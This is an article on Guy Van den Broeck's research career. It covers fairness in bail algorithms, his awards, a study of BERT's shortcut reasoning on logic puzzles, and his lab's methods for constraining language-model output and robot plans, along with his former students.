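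Van den Broeck and Choi also wrote a law journal article with the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman. In August 2018, California passed Senate Bill 10, which was to abolish money bail and replace it in part with an algorithm that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The law was on hold pending a referendum when the three presented their work at the We Robot conference in April 2019, and voters rejected it in November 2020. *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (2019) argues that such a law creates a tension between statewide standards of fairness and accuracy and tools that suit local conditions. It traces this tension through three technical problems. The first is that a permitted variable, such as a postcode, may be a proxy for a forbidden one, such as race, because it carries much of the same information. The second is Simpson's paradox, in which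 a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data, so a tool may look fair across the state and unfair in each county, or the other way round. The third is thresholding, since somebody must decide what score counts as high risk. The article recommends that lawmakers pay more attention to whether the state or local institutions have the authority to make these choices.

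### The Computers and Thought Award

In 2019 Van den Broeck received the Computers and Thought Award, which the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gives to outstanding young scientists in the field. IJCAI (2019) cited his contributions to statistical and relational AI and "the study of tractability in learning and reasoning". Royalties from *Computers and Thought*, a book edited by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, originally funded the prize. Terry Winograd was the first winner, in 1971, and Stuart Russell, who later sat on Van den Broeck's thesis jury, won it in 1995. Pedro Domingos, who had also worked on lifted inference, received the conference's mid-career prize in 2019.

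The winners spoke in Macao on 16 August. Van den Broeck's lecture was about the opportunities on a continuum between logic and learning, according to an attendee's post collected by AIhub (2019). Semantic loss and the decision diagrams sit at different points on such a continuum. Semantic loss adds a logical constraint to an ordinary neural network, while the decision diagrams start from the constraint and learn the probabilities. Another attendee found it remarkable that all three award speakers, Van den Broeck, Domingos and the Stanford professor Yoav Shoham, had concentrated on connecting neural networks with logic.

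In February 2020 Van den Broeck won a Sloan Research Fellowship, worth $75,000 over two years. He was one of 126 fellows that year in the United States and Canada, four of them at UCLA. He had also received a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation by then, according to UCLA Samueli's announcement. He was an assistant professor at the time, but the *Invited speaker* page for PGM 2020, a conference on probabilistic graphical models later that year, lists him as an associate professor.

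## Language models, former students and his present post (2022–2026)

In his 2019 award lecture, Van den Broeck spoke about a continuum between logic and learning. Large language models, which learn almost everything from text, soon became the best-known systems at the learning end. His group studied whether these models can learn logic from examples alone, and developed ways to impose logical requirements on them from outside.

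### Learning logic from examples

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on small logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts about Alice ("Alice is smart"), rules ("if smart and cautious, then sad") and a query ("Is Alice sad?"), and BERT must decide whether the answer follows from the facts and rules. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives, whose ordinary meanings don't matter, and takes a chain of at most six deductions to solve. The paper appeared at IJCAI in 2023.

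BERT is large enough to solve these puzzles. The researchers set its parameters by hand so that most layers each did one step of deduction, and this version solved every puzzle that needed up to ten steps. They then tested whether training on examples would produce an equivalent model.

They generated the examples in two ways. Under "rule priority", they drew facts and rules at random and then worked out which adjectives applied to Alice. Under "label priority", they first decided at random which adjectives applied and then drew facts and rules to match. Either method can produce any puzzle in the format, and the rules of logic are the same for both. Each data set had 560,000 puzzles. The table gives the percentage that BERT answered correctly, by the number of steps needed:

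| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule priority | Rule priority | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule priority | Label priority | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Label priority | Label priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Label priority | Rule priority | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

BERT did very well on new puzzles from the method it had trained on, but on some of the others it did little better than chance. Training on both kinds did not solve the problem. BERT then scored 95.6% on six-step puzzles from the mixture, but 55.2% on those from a slightly altered version of label priority.

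The researchers' explanation is that BERT relied on statistical clues. More rules mean more ways to prove something, so the answer is more often yes. Among rule-priority puzzles with 80 rules, it was yes 92.7% of the time. A model can therefore often guess the answer by counting rules instead of deducing it, but the strength of this clue depends on how the puzzles were generated. When the researchers rebalanced the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer in most puzzles, BERT's accuracy on six-step label-priority puzzles rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. This is good evidence that BERT had used the clue, but it still made many mistakes. Removing several clues at once soon becomes impractical, since balancing just one combination of three would have meant generating at least 55 times as many puzzles.

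Zhang and colleagues expected their conclusion to extend to other neural models, but they tested only BERT, which answers in a single pass. Later language models write out intermediate steps, and by late 2026 AI systems had produced computer-checkable proofs of major mathematical theorems. The experiment is best read as a finding about BERT trained this way.

### Steering a language model

Semantic loss, the lab's earlier method, discourages forbidden outputs but does not rule them out. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) showed how to rule them out while a language model generates text.

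A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a sentence must contain the word "park". Finding the next token that makes this most likely would require adding up the probabilities of all continuations that contain "park", and their number grows exponentially with length.

The researchers therefore look ahead with a second, simpler model, a hidden Markov model, which the probabilistic circuit framework covers. At each position in the text, this model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, which determines the probabilities of the current word and of the next state. What comes next depends only on the current state, so a program can add up the probabilities of all continuations step by step, working backwards from the end. The researchers train the hidden Markov model to imitate the language model,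 using a large amount of text that the language model generates. They do not need to retrain it for each new requirement.

For each possible next word, the program multiplies two numbers:

p(next word | text so far, requirement) ∝ p_LM(next word | text so far) × p_HMM(requirement | text so far, next word)

The language model supplies p_LM, and the hidden Markov model supplies p_HMM, its estimate of the chance that the finished text will meet the requirement. The symbol ∝ means the program then rescales the products so they add up to one.

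Take the unfinished sentence "They took the dog", which has to contain "park", and suppose that only two words can come next. The numbers are invented:

| Next word | Language model | Estimated chance of "park" | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| to | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.8 |

The language model alone would favour "home", but the combined program picks "to" four times out of five. "Home" remains possible because the sentence could continue "home from the park".

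If the sentence is close to its maximum length and a word would leave no room for "park", the estimate for that word is exactly zero and the program never picks it. The finished text is therefore guaranteed to meet the requirement if any text can, even if the hidden Markov model is a poor imitation.

The program only approximates the original language model's relative probabilities for the permitted texts, because it relies on the hidden Markov model's estimates of what will follow. A poor estimate can produce an awkward sentence but never a forbidden one. In tests with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, sentences improved as the hidden Markov model became better at imitating GPT-2.

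The 2023 system, GeLaTo, only handled keywords. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) presented its successor, Ctrl-G, which accepts any requirement that a deterministic finite automaton can check. Such an automaton reads a text from left to right and records its progress in a fixed number of states. For the phrase "gets cold", three states are enough: no progress yet, "gets" was the last word, and the whole phrase has appeared. The chance of meeting the requirement then depends only on the automaton's state, the hidden Markov model's state and the number of words left, so the program can calculate these chances before it starts writing.

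The researchers applied Ctrl-G to TULU2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and compared it with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4 on story editing. In the hardest test, each system had to fill a gap in a story using given phrases and keeping the word count within a set range. All of Ctrl-G's passages met both requirements, compared with 27% of GPT-4's. Human raters who did not know the requirements also scored the writing, and 82% of Ctrl-G's passages both met the requirements and scored above 3 out of 5 for quality, compared with 14% of GPT-4's. When the task was to continue a story, with no later text to fit, the raters scored GPT-4's writing higher, averaging 4.40 to Ctrl-G's 4.08. These results show how much the method can help a small model, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how newer models would do.

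The same researchers tried Ctrl-G on school mathematics. In 293 of 1,319 problems, TULU2 had left at least one given number out of its working. Requiring the model to use every given number raised its accuracy on those problems by 3.4 percentage points, to 28.3%. The gain is small because a solution can use all the right numbers and still be wrong.

### From exact rules to tone, and on to robots

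Some requirements, such as avoiding toxic language, have no exact definition. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) replaced the automaton with a simple classifier that gives each word a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights to estimate the probability that a whole text is non-toxic. This form makes it possible to calculate the average score over all possible continuations with the hidden Markov model.

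The researchers had GPT-2 continue each of 10,000 prompts 25 times. Without control, an automatic rating service found at least one toxic continuation for 25.4% of the prompts. TRACE reduced this to 2.6% and slowed generation by only about 10%. Direct preference optimization, which retrains the language model, also reached 2.6% but produced less varied text. Adding an attribute to TRACE takes seconds, and the researchers adapted it to the speaking styles of 76 characters in about three seconds each. TRACE does not guarantee the desired result, because a classifier that weighs each word separately can miss an insult made up of harmless words.

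*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song et al., 2026) returned to requirements that a text must meet exactly, and to the approximate choice among the texts that meet them. Its lead author, Meihua Dang, had been a master's student in the lab and was by then at Stanford. The program writes several drafts at once. As it writes, it copies drafts that would otherwise appear too rarely, compared with the language model's own preferences among permitted texts, and drops some that would appear too often. Using more drafts brings the results closer to those preferences.

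They tested this on commands for other software, which had to follow a strict format. The usual method blocks only words that break the format immediately, so it can run out of space before closing all its brackets. With 16 drafts, the usual method produced valid commands 95.4% of the time and the new method 100%. The share of correct commands rose less, from 69.7% to 71.6%, and the new method took about ten times as long as writing without any control. A smaller hidden Markov model reached 71.5% and took only about three times as long, which makes the largest one hard to justify for this task.

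*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to household robots. (Gwen Yidou-Weng is also the first author of the TRACE paper.) A robot's plan has to follow the right format and make physical sense; for example, the robot must open the dishwasher before putting a plate in. A single automaton for both kinds of rule would have about 350 million states, and the calculation would need 107 terabytes of memory. *Meta-Ctrl* instead uses one automaton for the wording of each command and another for the order of actions, which reduces the memory to 1.6 gigabytes.

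On VirtualHome, a simulated household, the method raised the success rate of a small Llama 3 model from 21.3% to 90.4%. On the BEHAVIOR benchmark, 89% of the plans ran to completion but only 34% achieved their goal, partly because the task descriptions left out necessary knowledge.

The trained imitation model contributed little to these successes. On VirtualHome, a version that treated all action sequences as equally likely did slightly better, at 90.7%. That version in effect counts the permitted continuations, much like the model counting in Van den Broeck's doctoral work. Yidou-Weng and colleagues attribute the result to rare but necessary actions. Plugging in an appliance never occurred in about 100 million tokens of sample text, so a faithful imitation model gives it almost no probability even when the task requires it. A search for permitted plans without any language model succeeded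 in 83.8% of cases, which suggests that much of the gain came from the rules.

The guarantee covers only the rules someone has encoded, applied to the room as the robot perceives it. In 60 trials with a real robot arm, all the plans were valid and 51 tasks succeeded. The others failed because the robot misidentified objects or could not grasp them.

### His position on learning and reasoning

In *AI can Learn from Data. But can it Learn to Reason?*, a May 2023 talk at the University of California, Irvine, Van den Broeck (2023) questioned the assumption that AI "will naturally learn to reason from data". He linked this assumption to expectations that AI would provide mental health services or decide who gets bail. The law journal article he co-wrote in 2019 was also about bail and dealt directly with regulation.

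Peter Clark, Oyvind Tafjord and Kyle Richardson had been more optimistic in 2020, holding, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, that neural models can learn to imitate correct reasoning reliably. The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. High accuracy on new problems supports the optimists, but the BERT experiment shows that this accuracy can disappear when the problems come from a different source. The experiment cannot show that every training method will fail. AI's later progress in mathematics favours the optimists, although computer-checked proofs also depend on proof checkers, which are symbolic programs.

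In April 2026 Van den Broeck gave an invited talk, *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models*, at ETAPS, a group of European software conferences. In the abstract, he noted that people now often equate reasoning with the chains of thought that language models write out. Historically, the term meant running algorithms that manipulate symbols and derive definite answers. He argued for building such algorithms into language models and named text generation, alignment, robot planning and mathematical reasoning as areas that benefit. The lab's experiments support this most clearly for text generation and robot planning, where the requirements can be stated exactly.

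### Former students and postdocs

Nine people had completed doctorates in the lab by June 2026, and five of them were assistant professors. The posts in the table come from the StarAI Lab's member list at that time, and the topics come from Van den Broeck's UCLA publication list.

| Graduate | Post | Work with Van den Broeck |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Holtzen | Assistant professor, Northeastern University | Exact inference for probabilistic programs |
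| Yitao Liang | Assistant professor, Peking University | Learning decision diagrams from data |
| Tal Friedman | Facebook | Finding the most likely values of selected variables |
| YooJung Choi | Assistant professor, Arizona State University | Probabilistic circuits and fairness |
| Pasha Khosravi | LinkedIn | Explaining outliers and predictions |
| Kareem Ahmed | Postdoc, University of California, Irvine | Neural networks with logical constraints |
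| Zhe Zeng | Assistant professor, University of Virginia | Inference with algebraic constraints |
| Anji Liu | Assistant professor, National University of Singapore | Larger probabilistic circuits and data compression |
| Honghua Zhang | xAI | Learning to reason and steering language models |

Todd Millstein co-advised Holtzen, and in 2020 they and Van den Broeck won a distinguished paper award from SIGPLAN, a programming languages association. Kai-Wei Chang, a co-author of the BERT study, co-advised Ahmed. The lab's former postdocs are Antonio Vergari, who went on to the University of Edinburgh, and Frederic Sala, now an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

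### The lab in late 2026

Van den Broeck was an associate professor and Samueli Fellow at the time of the Irvine talk in May 2023. The ETAPS programme of April 2026 lists him as a professor, and on his website he gives his title as Professor of Computer Science and Samueli Fellow.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped fund GeLaTo, Ctrl-G and both 2026 papers on controlling language models. RelationalAI also supported the GeLaTo work with a gift, and Zhang and colleagues disclosed that Van den Broeck had a financial interest in the company.

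By November 2026, the StarAI Lab's website listed 284 publications. Several recent papers concern diffusion language models, which can fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. Another recent paper, in *PLOS Genetics*, describes a tractable model of genetic variation. A paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference treats chains of thought as probabilistic programs, and a workshop paper covers training the small models that stand in for language models.

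The doctoral students include Poorva Garg, Daniel Israel and Yidou-Weng. Yidou-Weng writes on her website that she aims to integrate tractable models with large language models to make exact reasoning efficient and the combined systems easier to explain.
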